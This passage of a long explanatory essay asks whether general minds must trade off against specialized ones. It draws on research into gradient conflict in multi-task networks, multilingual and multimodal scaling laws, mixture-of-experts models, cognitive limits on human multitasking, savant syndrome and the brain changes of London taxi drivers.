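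Sharing a parameter can also help. Suppose the network doesn't know the targets 1 and −1 and has to estimate them from noisy examples, where the noise has a variance of 8. With n examples of each task, separate parameters give an expected loss of 8/n on each task, while one shared parameter gives 1 + 4/n:

| Examples per task | Separate parameters | One shared parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
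| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

With one example per task, a compromise based on twice the data beats a separate guess. With 16, each task is better off alone.

### Measuring conflict by gradients

The same definition works for real networks, which have millions or billions of parameters. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. They argue that conflict does the most harm when one gradient is much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. The larger gradient then determines the step, which helps that gradient's task less and hurts the other task more than it would if the loss didn't curve.

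Their remedy removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. If g and h are the gradients of two conflicting tasks, it replaces g with g − (g·h / |h|²) h, and does the same to h. They tested it on simulated robot tasks such as pressing a button. A single network trained this way learned all 10 tasks in one set and about 70% of the 50 in another, whereas ordinary joint training learned fewer than half in each. Separate networks for each task eventually did as well, but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger one.

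In the one-parameter case, this surgery cannot improve on the frontier. Starting from w = 3 and taking small steps, it stops near w = 1, where the gradients begin to conflict, and leaves task B with a loss of about 4. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found much the same in practice in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained networks to translate English into French and Chinese, and traced a frontier by varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. Gradient surgery and four similar methods reached only points on that frontier. Some of the gains reported in earlier papers disappeared once Xin and colleagues tuned the ordinary method properly. They did not test the robot tasks, where ordinary training may have got stuck well short of the frontier.

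Making the translation network up to four times deeper did move the frontier, improving the available results in both languages. Even the deepest version trained slightly faster than a small network that used one of the gradient methods. Xin and colleagues also tried replacing Chinese with Romanian, for which they had only 610,000 examples, compared with 41 million for French. The tradeoff on new text then disappeared, and a single mixture was best for both languages.

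*Recon* (2023) comes closer to adding the parameter v. It reports that gradient surgery reduces the number of conflicts only slightly, and sometimes increases it. Its method finds the parameters with the most conflict and gives each task a separate copy of them.

Conflict also seems to become rarer as networks get larger. *PiKE* (2025) reports that it is common in vision networks and small language models but rare in the training of large language models, where the gradients of different tasks mostly agree or are nearly at right angles. However, tasks can conflict over some parameters even when their overall gradients are at right angles, as they do over w in the two-parameter case. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) describes a model trained on mathematics and question answering whose overall gradients looked unrelated, although they consistently conflicted in some parts of the network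 and agreed in others.

In nine of the 16 small experiments in *One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the gradients agreed, yet the next update could still do considerable damage. A somewhat better warning sign was how far one update reversed the previous update's effect on the model's output. This correlated at 0.40 with later damage, though with so few experiments the true value could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.69. The tradeoff in gradients at one moment is therefore a poor guide to what the finished network can do.

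### Vision tasks and the size of the network

Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, compared trained networks instead. They used about 4 million images of building interiors and five tasks: labeling objects, estimating depth, finding the orientation of surfaces, detecting edges, and detecting distinctive points. They trained a separate network on each possible combination of tasks, then compared each two-task network with two single-task networks that each used half as much computation.

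On average, training on two tasks together made performance 1.15% worse in a small network of about 4 million parameters, but 13.54% better in one with 16.5 million. Performance on edge detection was 35% worse when the small network learned it together with object labeling, but 28% better when the larger network did.

But the averages overstate the change. Each of the ten pairs gives two results, one for each task, and nine of these 20 results were negative in the small network and eight in the larger one. The improvement came mainly from very large gains in detecting edges and points. The results for the two networks were almost uncorrelated (0.08), so which tasks suffered depended partly on the network. With 5% of the images, 12 of the 20 results were negative, so scarce data didn't favor sharing here as it does in the simple calculation above.

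Learning surface orientation alongside another task improved the other task in 15 of 16 cases across all the experiments, but performance on surface orientation itself usually got worse. When Standley and colleagues had enough computing power for five full-size networks, the best combination still included three that had each trained on three tasks. For those tasks, a network trained on several tasks did better than one trained on a single task.

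Language models show similar benefits. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) finds that models trained without mathematics improve more slowly with extra data on HumanEval, a programming test.

### The price of another language

Languages allow a cleaner test, because researchers can add them one at a time to the same kind of network. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues trained models of the same size on different numbers of languages and tested whether they could tell if one sentence followed from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 helped, especially for languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, performance declined in every language, and average accuracy was 67.7% with 100 languages, compared with 71.8% with 7. Conneau and colleagues called this the curse of multilinguality.

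With a wider network, the 30-language model performed as well as the 7-language one. The 100-language model was wider still but performed worse, partly because all the languages had to share a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The final model had 550 million parameters, a larger vocabulary and much more training text. It handled 100 languages and was competitive on English tests with RoBERTa, a strong English-only model.

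Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, later measured the price over 774 training runs, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. For a model with N parameters that learns K languages from D tokens of text in each, they fitted the formula:

loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

The other letters are constants. The second term grows with the number of languages, so a model needs more parameters to compensate. The third term shrinks because text in one language helps the model with others, so each language needs less text of its own. To handle four times as many languages equally well, a model needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text.

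Multiplying these gives 3.8 times the training computation. If the formula holds for a single language too, one model for four languages takes slightly less computation to train than four separate models, and it uses far less memory than the four combined. However, it needs about 1.4 times as much computation as a single-language model for each token it processes. English loses the most efficiency from multilingual training because it gains less from other languages than they gain from it, while Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese each benefit from training on the other two.

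A model trained on one task can still outperform a model of the same size that was first trained on many, if it is trained for long enough. Longpre and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on a single language, starting either from scratch or from a multilingual model. The models that started from a multilingual one did better at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

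### Combining speech, text and images

In Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, the different tasks were to predict different kinds of data, or modalities, such as text, speech, images and code. From more than 250 experiments, they concluded that a model trained on two modalities has a loss of:

average of the two separate losses − C + A / N^α + B / D^β

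Here N is again the number of parameters, but D is the total amount of data. C measures how much training on one modality can help with another, and the last two terms measure how much the modalities compete. Competition shrinks as the model and the data grow, while C stays the same, so joint training should beat separate training past a certain size. For speech and text, the formula gave 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens as the combination that reaches this point with the least compute. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it beat separate speech and text models, as predicted.

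This is good evidence that growth can turn a conflict into a benefit, because the prediction came before the large model was trained. But the formula concerns the average over both modalities, so a model could pass the crossover by improving greatly on speech and losing a little on text. It then wouldn't dominate the text specialist.

Besides size, the kind of training data matters. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained small networks on images and recordings of digits. One task was to give the last digit of the sum of a pictured digit and a spoken one, so neither the picture nor the recording was any use alone. Only examples containing both reduced the error on this task, and only once there were about 2,900 of them. A network that saw all its paired examples early learned the skill, then forgot it during later training on unpaired ones. A network specialized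 in only images or only sound would fail this task, however good it was at its own.

### Interference between skills after pretraining

Developers first train a language model on a huge range of text, then improve particular skills in a stage called post-training. In 2026 several teams used small models to test whether these skills interfere with each other.

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found that models trained jointly on mathematics and open-ended chat did worse than specialists in either. Even a mixture with 90% mathematics fell short of training on mathematics alone. The order of training also mattered. A model that learned chat first ended 1.3 points behind the mathematics specialist on mathematics, while one that learned mathematics first ended 9.6 points behind the chat specialist on chat. Training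 on mathematics had made the model's output less varied, which left it less room to improve at chat. Applying gradient surgery separately to each part of the network raised average scores by more than 4 points over ordinary joint training.

The harm to other abilities is mostly small compared with the gains. In *CARE-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters gained 8.2 points in mathematics from training on mathematics alone and lost about one point each in chat and following instructions. When the model learned to follow instructions first, later training on chat and mathematics erased about a fifth of its improvement at following them. A method designed to reduce such conflicts produced a single model that beat the specialist models in mathematics and chat and came within half a point of the specialist in following instructions.

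*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found little interference at all. It started with another 4-billion-parameter model and trained five specialists, as well as one model on all five domains together. It also merged the specialists into a single model of the same size. These are the scores on one test from each domain:

| Test | Before | Specialist in that domain | Trained on all five | Specialists merged |
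| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| BFCL v3 (using software tools) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |

The jointly trained model beat the relevant specialist on six of the nine tests, though it had trained for 1,000 steps and each specialist for only 400. Training it took 58% as much compute as training all five specialists and merging them. The mathematics specialist scored higher on GPQA Diamond than the science specialist, 58.5 to 53.8. The one clear disadvantage of joint training was that it severely weakened the model's ability to check its own intermediate steps.

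The tasks probably explain part of the disagreement with Cai and colleagues. A program could check the answers in all five domains, whereas another model judged the responses in open-ended chat, and its rewards may have pushed training in a different direction. The merged model is still hard to reconcile with a strict limit on capacity. If each specialist had needed all 4 billion parameters for its own skill, five of them could not have fitted into one model of that size with so little loss.

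### Many experts in one model

A model can also gain capacity without doing more computation for every question. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts. For each token, a small network called a router scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. A model with 64 experts that uses two per token has far more parameters than a model with two experts, but does nearly the same computation. In the simple case above, a router could send task A to an expert with w = 1 and task B to one with w = −1. Both losses would be 0, and each answer would use only one of the two stored parameters.

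Goldfeder and colleagues regard building mixture-of-experts models as an admission that generality has limits, because the models' breadth comes from specialized parts. They have a point, as routing works by letting unrelated tasks use partly different parameters. But a mixture-of-experts model is more unified than a set of separate specialist models. Its experts train together and share other layers, developers usually don't assign them subjects, and a single answer can draw on many of them.

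On either description, the whole system counts as one mind. The difference matters more for tasks like adding a pictured digit to a spoken one. Isolated specialists can't do such tasks unless something combines their knowledge, so a router that only picked the right specialist would not be enough.

Routing doesn't remove all interference. Lin and colleagues also worked with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Their training method emphasizes one domain at each step and discourages each update from undoing the previous one. The average score was 5.7% higher than with the best competing method, the surgery of Cai and colleagues, so that method had left room for improvement.

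Specialization can also be a temporary stage of training. *To Mix or To Merge* notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained specialist models separately and then merged them, while the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 trained each model on several domains together.

### When a generalist overtakes a specialist

OpenAI tuned a system for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, partly by hand-designing how it would generate and choose answers. In 2025 the company reported that o3, a later and more general reasoning model, did better than that system without a hand-designed strategy. This shows that a general system can overtake a specialized one as it improves. But o3 was newer and had more training, so the result doesn't show that a system can become more general without performing worse on particular tasks when the amount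 of training is fixed.

Specialized models still lead in some fields, including protein structure prediction. But AlphaFold's success doesn't show that learning other tasks would make it worse at predicting protein structures. Testing that would require training it on other tasks as well, while keeping its size and its protein training the same. A general model that lags behind AlphaFold may have been trained on too little of the right data.

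A general model can also run AlphaFold as a tool and report its predictions, much as a biologist does. Together they have AlphaFold's accuracy on proteins and the general model's range on other tasks. This approach only works in fields where someone has already built a specialized model.

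## Learning quickly against doing several things at once

A mind can learn two tasks well and still be unable to do both at once. In a 1975 experiment by Shaffer, people learned fairly easily to repeat words they heard while typing other words they read. But even after extensive practice, they failed to type the words they heard while reading the others aloud, though both pairs of tasks use the ears, eyes, voice and hands.

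In *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, Musslick, Saxe and colleagues attribute the difference to the representations the brain uses between sensory input and movement. Repeating speech needs only representations of sounds, and copying text needs only those of spellings. Dictation and reading aloud each need both, so they compete. Musslick and colleagues argue that these shared representations cause the limit, and that control restricts people to one task to prevent interference. An older view attributes the limit to a central controller in the brain that can direct only one demanding task at a time.

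### Two ways to wire the Stroop task

In the Stroop task, a person sees a color word in ink of another color, such as GREEN in red ink, and has to name the ink color. People take longer and make more mistakes than when the ink matches the word. In a 1990 network model by Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, two pathways lead to a spoken response, one from the ink through units that represent colors and the other from the letters through units that represent words. The word pathway is stronger because people read so much, so without instructions the network would output "green". A control signal for naming colors boosts the color pathway enough for the network to output "red".

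Musslick and colleagues add a hand that can press a different button for each color or word. The network then has four tasks: naming the ink, reading the word, pressing the button for the ink and pressing the button for the word. In a shared layout, the color units and the word units all connect to both the voice and the hand, so two colors and two words need four internal units. In a separate layout, each task has its own pair of units, for a total of eight.

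Suppose the network has to name the ink while pressing the button for the word. One task runs from color to voice and the other from word to hand, so they share no input or output. They still interfere in the shared layout, because the word units there also connect to the voice for reading aloud. When these units become active for the button press, they also send "green" to the voice, where it competes with "red", the name of the ink. In the separate layout, the word units that serve the hand have no connection to the voice, so the network can do both tasks at once.

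The shared layout is faster to learn because the network can use what it learned in one task when it starts another. Say it takes 1,000 examples to learn to recognize one kind of input and 100 more to link it to one kind of response. If practice at recognition carries over fully between tasks, the shared network needs 2,400 examples for the four tasks and the separate one needs 4,400. With ten kinds of input and ten kinds of response, there are 100 tasks, and the shared network needs 20,000 examples while the separate one needs 110,000.

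*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) tested the trade-off between learning quickly and doing several things at once in deep networks by varying how many internal units the tasks shared. With more sharing, the networks learned faster but did worse at performing tasks simultaneously. Even networks designed with no shared units made some errors, so separating the units did not remove all the interference.

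### How many tasks can run together

*Multitasking versus multiplexing* (Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a large network can perform many tasks at once when some of them overlap. The team simulated networks with between 10 and 1,000 pathways, one for each task. In their main comparison, each input also fed about 20% of the other outputs, and these stray signals favored the wrong answer 75% of the time. The team then searched for the number of simultaneously active pathways that gave the best overall performance.

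In a simple linear model, the best number of pathways to run at once was 7 out of 10, 17 out of 100, and only 20 to 23 out of 1,000. When each pathway was a drift-diffusion process, like the model of the moving-dots task, the best number stayed below 14 even with 1,000 pathways. If the pathways had not overlapped, all 1,000 could have run at once.

A larger network could still run more tasks at once if its pathways didn't also overlap more. In these networks, each input fed two outputs for other tasks when there were 10 pathways, and 200 when there were 1,000. Suppose instead that each task conflicts with five others, whatever the network's size. We can pick a task, drop the five that conflict with it, and repeat, so at least a sixth of the tasks can run together. That is 167 out of 1,000, or 1,667 out of 10,000. Feng and colleagues support their figure of 20% with maps of the connections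 between areas of the macaque brain, which gave 15% and 23%. But these maps don't show whether the share stays the same as a brain or network grows.

*Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri, Musslick and colleagues, 2017) found that the maximum number of simultaneous tasks grows in proportion to network size. The researchers estimate this maximum by listing which tasks conflict and looking for the largest set without conflicts. To check the method, they trained 480 small networks on between 4 and 30 tasks. The predicted maximum agreed almost perfectly with the largest set of tasks each network could perform together at 90% accuracy.

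However, the maximum applies only to well-chosen tasks. Petri and colleagues also calculated how many tasks a network can expect to do together when a fixed number come up at random. The result grows much more slowly than the network, but it could not have kept pace because it can't exceed the number of tasks that come up. Random tasks are still a serious problem when overlap is common. If any two tasks have a 20% chance of conflicting, independently of other pairs, five random tasks can all run together about 11% of the time, and ten can do so about once in 23,000 times.

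Capacity also depends on how the overlap is arranged. Musslick and colleagues examined every possible arrangement of small networks, with up to eight kinds of input and eight kinds of response. Capacity fell steeply as tasks overlapped more, but less steeply when most of the overlap was at a single output. In larger networks with random connections, adding layers reduced capacity because it gave pathways more places to cross. This may help explain why people usually manage only one demanding task at a time, while Feng and colleagues' simple models can perform ten or more.

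### Seeing what is similar and telling things apart

Shared representations cause a related problem within a single task. To generalize, a mind has to treat similar things alike, but this makes them easier to confuse when it handles several at once. *Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for this conflict.

Imagine colors spread evenly around a circle. A model sees two random colors and then a third, called the probe. In the similarity test, it has to say which of the two is closer to the probe. In the identification test, the probe is identical to one of the two, and the model has to say which. Suppose the model treats every color within a certain range of the probe as equally similar to it, and every color outside that range as equally different. If only one of the two colors is in range, the model picks it. Otherwise it guesses. Writing b for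 the share of all colors that are in range, the chances of success are:

similarity = 1/2 + b − b²

identification = 1 − b/2

In the identification test, the right color is always in range, so the model has to guess only when the other one is in range too, which happens with probability b. In the similarity test, it does best when exactly one color is likely to be in range. The last column of the table shows identification with ten colors to choose from instead of two:

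| Share in range (b) | Similarity, two colors | Identification, two colors | Identification, ten colors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 95% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 88% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10% |

Up to b = 0.5, a wider range improves similarity judgments but worsens identification. Beyond that, both get worse. A model with the best range for judging similarity between two colors can therefore identify one color among ten only 20% of the time. With many colors, identification accuracy falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of colors.

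Nurisso and colleagues call this frontier universal because it is the same for colors, dates or any other evenly spread items. Uneven spacing lowers the similarity score. The frontier does depend on how coarsely the model measures similarity. If similarity fades steadily to zero across the range instead of dropping suddenly, both scores can reach 81% at once, compared with 75% in the table. If similarity falls exponentially with distance and the model can detect arbitrarily small amounts of it, both scores approach 100% as the fall gets steeper. So the conflict comes from limited precision, and a more precise mind can score higher on both.

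Nurisso and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave this way by teaching a small one to judge similarity among 50 points on a circle. Its similarity and identification scores both rose at first. After reaching the frontier for steadily fading similarity, the network moved along it, getting better at identification and worse at similarity. The team also trained an image network on 200 bird species, varying the rewards for naming the species and for judging which species were more closely related. Giving relatedness more weight generally improved those judgments and made identification worse. But at one setting of the similarity range both improved, so that network had not been on its frontier.

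The results for language models fit the formula less well. Three small models were given the birth years of up to 100 people and had to identify who was born in a given year, or closest to it. They were good at finding exact matches, and their accuracy fell only slowly as the list grew, although the formula with b = 0.25 predicts 4% accuracy for 100 people. Their accuracy at finding the person born closest to a given year never exceeded 70%.

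The results from two models that could also process images were closer to the theory. The task was to find which of 4 to 12 colored squares matched a target. Accuracy fell as the number of squares rose, and the formula fitted the decline after the researchers chose a value of b for each model.

Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also assumes a mind represents each item as a whole rather than building it from parts. Written numbers are an exception. Someone who reads 1641 and 1642 digit by digit can easily tell them apart, and can subtract to find which is closer to 1650 without having to rely on a vague sense of similarity.

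### What it costs to avoid the conflict

Practice can separate pathways that tasks once shared in a brain or neural network. Musslick and colleagues argue that shared representations help at first because they speed up learning, and that practicing tasks at the same time then encourages separate ones. During such practice, a stray signal from the word units to the voice causes an error, so training favors a route for the button press that bypasses the voice. In people, this would be part of how a demanding skill becomes automatic.

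A separate route needs extra units and training, and it loses some of the benefit of learning from other tasks. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) treats the choice as an optimization problem whose answer depends on the demands of the environment. Suppose a separate route takes 1,000 extra practice trials of one second each and saves 0.8 seconds each time the two tasks are done together. It takes 1,250 uses to make up the practice time, so a separate route makes sense for a pianist's two hands but not for two tasks that someone does together twice a year. Practice may also fail, as it did for the people who tried to take dictation while reading aloud.

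A mind can also do the tasks in turn, which takes longer. Fischer and Plessow (2015), in *Efficient multitasking*, argue that people can shift between parallel and serial work rather than being limited to one. But combining tasks slows people down considerably. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* reports an average delay of 797 milliseconds across six studies, some of which included people with impaired mental control.

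A fast machine may lose almost nothing by doing tasks one at a time. If each answer takes 10 milliseconds and has to arrive within a second, the machine can handle 100 tasks one after another without missing a deadline. It misses deadlines only when the tasks together need more time than is available.

Copying is a more powerful remedy because it lets a machine learn quickly with shared representations and then do several tasks at once by running a copy for each. In the Stroop example, two copies of the shared network have eight internal units in total, as many as the separate layout, but the machine has to learn the tasks only once. It may not have to store the parameters twice, because a computer can apply one set of parameters to many inputs while keeping the resulting activity separate. A brain can't do this, since its connections are part of the same tissue that carries the activity.

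Copies still need processing power and working memory for each task, and they have to communicate if one task depends on the other. They also don't help if both tasks need the same voice or hand.

The conflict between learning quickly and doing several things at once is one of the stronger candidates for an intrinsic tradeoff because it doesn't depend on a peculiarity of human brains. Any set of units that can hold only one pattern at a time can't serve two tasks that need different patterns at once. At any finite budget, a mind that takes on enough simultaneous tasks will have to slow down or do some of them worse. But a machine that can copy itself doesn't have to give up fast learning to do several tasks at once, and a larger budget lets it do more of them. With enough hardware for 1,000 copies, it could use one to take dictation, another to read aloud, and the remaining 998 for other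 work.

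## Savants, trained experts and the costs of human brains

All of a brain's skills share the same tissue and the same hours of practice, because a brain can't run copies of itself. Hoel cites savants, who combine an extraordinary ability with serious difficulties elsewhere, as evidence that skills compete for these resources. If savants have these difficulties because of their ability, human brains at least face the kind of tradeoff he describes.

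### People with one extraordinary skill

In *The savant syndrome*, the psychiatrist Darold Treffert describes a rare condition in which people with serious mental disabilities have an "island of genius". Their skills are usually in music, art, mathematics, mechanical or spatial work, or calendar calculation (naming the weekday of a given date). An exceptional memory always accompanies the skill. Most savants have modest "splinter skills", such as memorizing license plates. Treffert thought probably fewer than 100 living savants had a skill that would be spectacular even in someone without a disability.

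Estimates of how common savants are vary widely. The usual figure of one in ten comes from a 1978 survey by Bernard Rimland, in which parents of 531 out of 5,400 autistic children reported special abilities. Beate Hermelin's estimate was as low as one or two in 200. *From High Intellectual Potential to Asperger Syndrome*, a review, reports much higher rates from two later studies. Howlin and colleagues (2009) found unusual skills in 28.5% of their autistic participants, and a team led by Meilleur found at least one special skill in 62.5% of 254. The estimates differ partly because studies use different definitions, according to *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron, 2014). Among people with intellectual disabilities in general, a survey of 583 facilities found a rate of 1.4 per 1,000.

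The best-known savant is probably Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man* and appears in Scientific American Mind's *Islands of Genius* (2003). According to Treffert, he memorized more than 6,000 books and could give directions through American cities street by street. He read two pages at once, one with each eye. Scans showed brain damage, including the absence of a corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that joins the two halves of the brain. He relied on his father for everyday tasks such as dressing.

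The psychologist Alexander Luria could find no distinct limits to the memory of Solomon Shereshevskii, whom he called S. in a 1968 book. Yet S. complained that he was bad at remembering faces because people's expressions kept changing. He seemed to see a new pattern each time, whereas most people pick out a few lasting features of a face.

S.'s memory for detail seems to have made him bad at recognizing faces, much as a model that separates similar colors very sharply is bad at judging which are alike. But his case doesn't show that a perfect memory has to have this effect, because someone who remembers every expression has all the information needed to work out what the expressions have in common. S. may not have taken that extra step, or may not have had time for it.

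### Where the skills might come from

In *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, Snyder (2009) argues that everyone has savant skills but most people can't access them. On his theory, the brain registers raw details, such as the exact lines of a face, then groups them into concepts and keeps the details out of awareness. He proposes that savants have lost some of this blocking. That would be a tradeoff, because concepts let people act quickly on partial information, but blocking the details leaves most people unable to draw what they see.

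Some people do gain such skills through brain damage. The neurologist Bruce Miller described 12 patients who developed exceptional artistic or musical abilities along with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys the front and sides of the brain. Snyder's team tried to produce a similar effect temporarily in healthy people. They used slow magnetic pulses to suppress the left anterior temporal lobe, a region that handles the meanings of words and objects.

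In the first experiment, the drawing style of four of the 11 people changed markedly, and two of those four also got better at spotting a repeated word in a familiar proverb. In another, 12 people saw between 50 and 150 items for a second and a half and guessed how many there were. Ten guessed better just after the pulses, and eight of those ten were worse again an hour later. In a third, 14 people had 36% fewer false memories after stimulation, while their true memories stayed intact.

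These experiments were very small, and Snyder calls the evidence preliminary and says that independent researchers need to replicate it. Later work on related tasks has had mixed results. Chi and Snyder (2011), in *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation*, gave 60 people a puzzle that required a new approach. Of those who received fake stimulation, 20% solved it. Three times that share solved it when stimulation made the left anterior temporal lobe less excitable and the right one more excitable. But Aihara, Ogawa and colleagues (2017), in *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe*, stimulated only the right side in 66 people and found no significant effect on verbal puzzles. Okamoto, Seiyama and colleagues (2024) suppressed a different part of the left temporal lobe, and the 16 people in their analysis became worse at copying complex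 designs from memory. None of these studies repeated Snyder's drawing or counting experiments, so it is still unclear whether those effects are real.

Even if they are, better access to detail is only half of a tradeoff. Snyder cites other experiments in which suppressing the same region made people worse at understanding words and pictures, which is the cost his theory predicts. To show that the gain and the loss occur together, researchers would have to measure both in the same people under the same stimulation.

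Other theories explain savant skills by how autistic people think and spend their time. The psychologist Francesca Happé emphasizes a detail-focused style of thinking, in which people notice parts before wholes. Happé and Pedro Vital also suggested that people who take little interest in the social world have more time and attention left for their skill. Julia Simner and colleagues instead attribute savant skills to practice driven by an obsessive urge to rehearse. With enough training, even ordinary people can memorize thousands of digits of pi.

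In *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas with questionnaires. They compared 44 autistic adults who said they had a savant skill, 36 who said they had none, and 31 people without autism. The savants reported more sensitivity to sights and sounds, a stronger drive to analyze systems, and more interest in technical and spatial matters than the other autistic group. They also scored higher on one of four measures of obsessiveness, which included taking a long time to get things "just right". They did not report being more focused on detail.

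Of these theories, Happé and Vital's is the closest to a tradeoff over a limited resource. They suggest that savants develop their skill with attention that would otherwise go to people. This implies that savants should have poorer social skills than other autistic people. Hughes and colleagues found no such difference, and their statistical analysis favored the conclusion that there is none. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* notes that earlier studies of autistic people found, if anything, better social skills or fewer autistic traits in those with special abilities.

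In a second experiment, Hughes and colleagues taught calendar calculation online to 13 autistic savants who couldn't already do it, 10 other autistic people and 35 people without autism. After about 35 minutes of training, the savants got roughly 74% of the dates right, compared with 58% for the other autistic group and 77% for the people without autism. These differences were not statistically significant. On the harder dates, the savants took almost 18 seconds per answer, while the other two groups took about 12.

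So the savants showed no special gift for the calendar's rules before they had practiced them. Hughes and colleagues think the savants were slow because they checked their answers more, which would fit the practice theory. Small groups and reliance on people's own reports of their skills limit the evidence. If the theory is right, savants do give up time they could spend on other things when they practice the piano, as does anyone who practices a skill.

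### Whether the difficulty pays for the skill

Case reports can make two traits look connected when they aren't. Suppose that in a population of a million, one person in 1,000 has an extraordinary memory and one in 50 has an intellectual disability, and that neither affects the other. Then 20 people have both, and 980 have the memory without the disability. Only the 20 count as savants, because the definition requires a contrast between the exceptional ability and the person's other abilities. A reader of their case reports might conclude that an extraordinary memory weakens most other abilities, although in this population it doesn't. Even if disability made such a memory five times rarer, four people would still have both.

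Autistic people with greater difficulties do not seem more likely to have a special skill. In Howlin and colleagues' sample, nobody with a non-verbal IQ below 50 had one, and Meilleur's team found that skills became more common as intelligence rose. *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants* (2017) reports that autistic children with savant skills had much better working memory than those without, and did better on tests of analytic skill. These findings are hard to reconcile with a tradeoff between savant skills and general ability.

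Autism may still contribute to savant skills, which appear to be far more common in autistic people than in non-autistic people with intellectual disabilities. But a trait can produce both a difficulty and a skill without the skill depending on the difficulty. For example, someone who loves repetition may find conversation tiring and enjoy playing piano scales, and learning to enjoy conversation need not make them a worse pianist.

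The case of Nadia, an autistic girl, is the strongest evidence against this. She drew with exceptional realism from the age of three, when she had no language. At school she had intensive help with language, learned to speak in sentences of two or three words, and gradually lost her ability to draw realistically. For a while she drew in both her old style and an infant's, sometimes on the same sheet of paper.

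Researchers disagree about how typical she was. Snyder says that savant skills are known to fade or disappear as people mature. Treffert (2013), in *Savant Syndrome*, calls Nadia the exception. He reports that in the many savants he had worked with or knew about, training the talent improved language and social skills without any loss of the talent. He drew on many more cases, but he was reporting clinical impressions, not a controlled comparison. It is also unclear whether Nadia lost her ability because she learned to speak or for some other reason at about the same time.

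Kaura, the blogger who replied to Kelly and Hoel, adds that savants with few impairments would be hard to explain if the conflict between abilities were built into thinking itself. Such people do seem to exist. Treffert says that most savants have IQs between 50 and 70, but that some reach 125 or more. He writes that most people who acquire a skill after a brain injury lose some other ability, but a few lose nothing, including one who was struck by lightning. If that is right, those few had room before the injury to gain a skill without losing another ability. But thorough tests might have found a hidden loss, and a single loss would be enough to make a person's case consistent with a tradeoff.

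Kaura's explanation for the more usual pattern is that an injury that happens to release a skill will probably damage something else too, because there are many more ways to harm a brain than to improve it. In that case, we can learn about injuries from the damage, but not much about what the skill requires.

### London taxi drivers

Taxi drivers are better evidence because researchers can follow the same people while they learn a skill. London drivers usually spend three or four years learning "the Knowledge", the about 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest they have to know to get a license.

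Maguire and colleagues compared London taxi drivers with bus drivers in 2006. The taxi drivers knew more about London landmarks and how they lie relative to each other, but they were worse at redrawing a complex abstract figure from memory after a delay. They also had more gray matter at the back of the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, and less at the front.

Woollett and Maguire (2009), in *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, examined how far this weakness extends by giving a much larger set of tests to 20 taxi drivers and 20 other men. The taxi drivers again recalled less of the figure, a difference that works out to about one standard deviation. They were also slower to learn where 16 objects belonged on a board and worse at remembering which words went together. But they did as well as the other men at recognizing single items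 they had seen before, and on tests of working memory, attention and reasoning. If knowing London weakens other abilities, it mainly weakens the ability to form new associations.

Perhaps people who are bad at such tests are drawn to taxi driving. To find out, Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, tested 79 trainees before they began, along with 31 men who never trained, and retested most of them three or four years later. At the start, the groups didn't differ in intelligence, memory or brain structure. Later, the 39 retested trainees who had qualified were better than the untrained men at judging distances between landmarks, but worse at recalling a complex figure after half an hour. Gray matter at the back of their hippocampus had also increased.

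The 20 retested trainees who failed to qualify also did better than the untrained men on the landmark test, but they were not significantly worse on the figure test. They had studied only half as many hours a week as the trainees who qualified. Based on average weekly hours and months of training, they studied for roughly 2,600 hours in total, compared with 5,800 for those who qualified. Learning may worsen performance on the figure test only when it is very extensive, or 20 people may have been too few to reveal a smaller effect.

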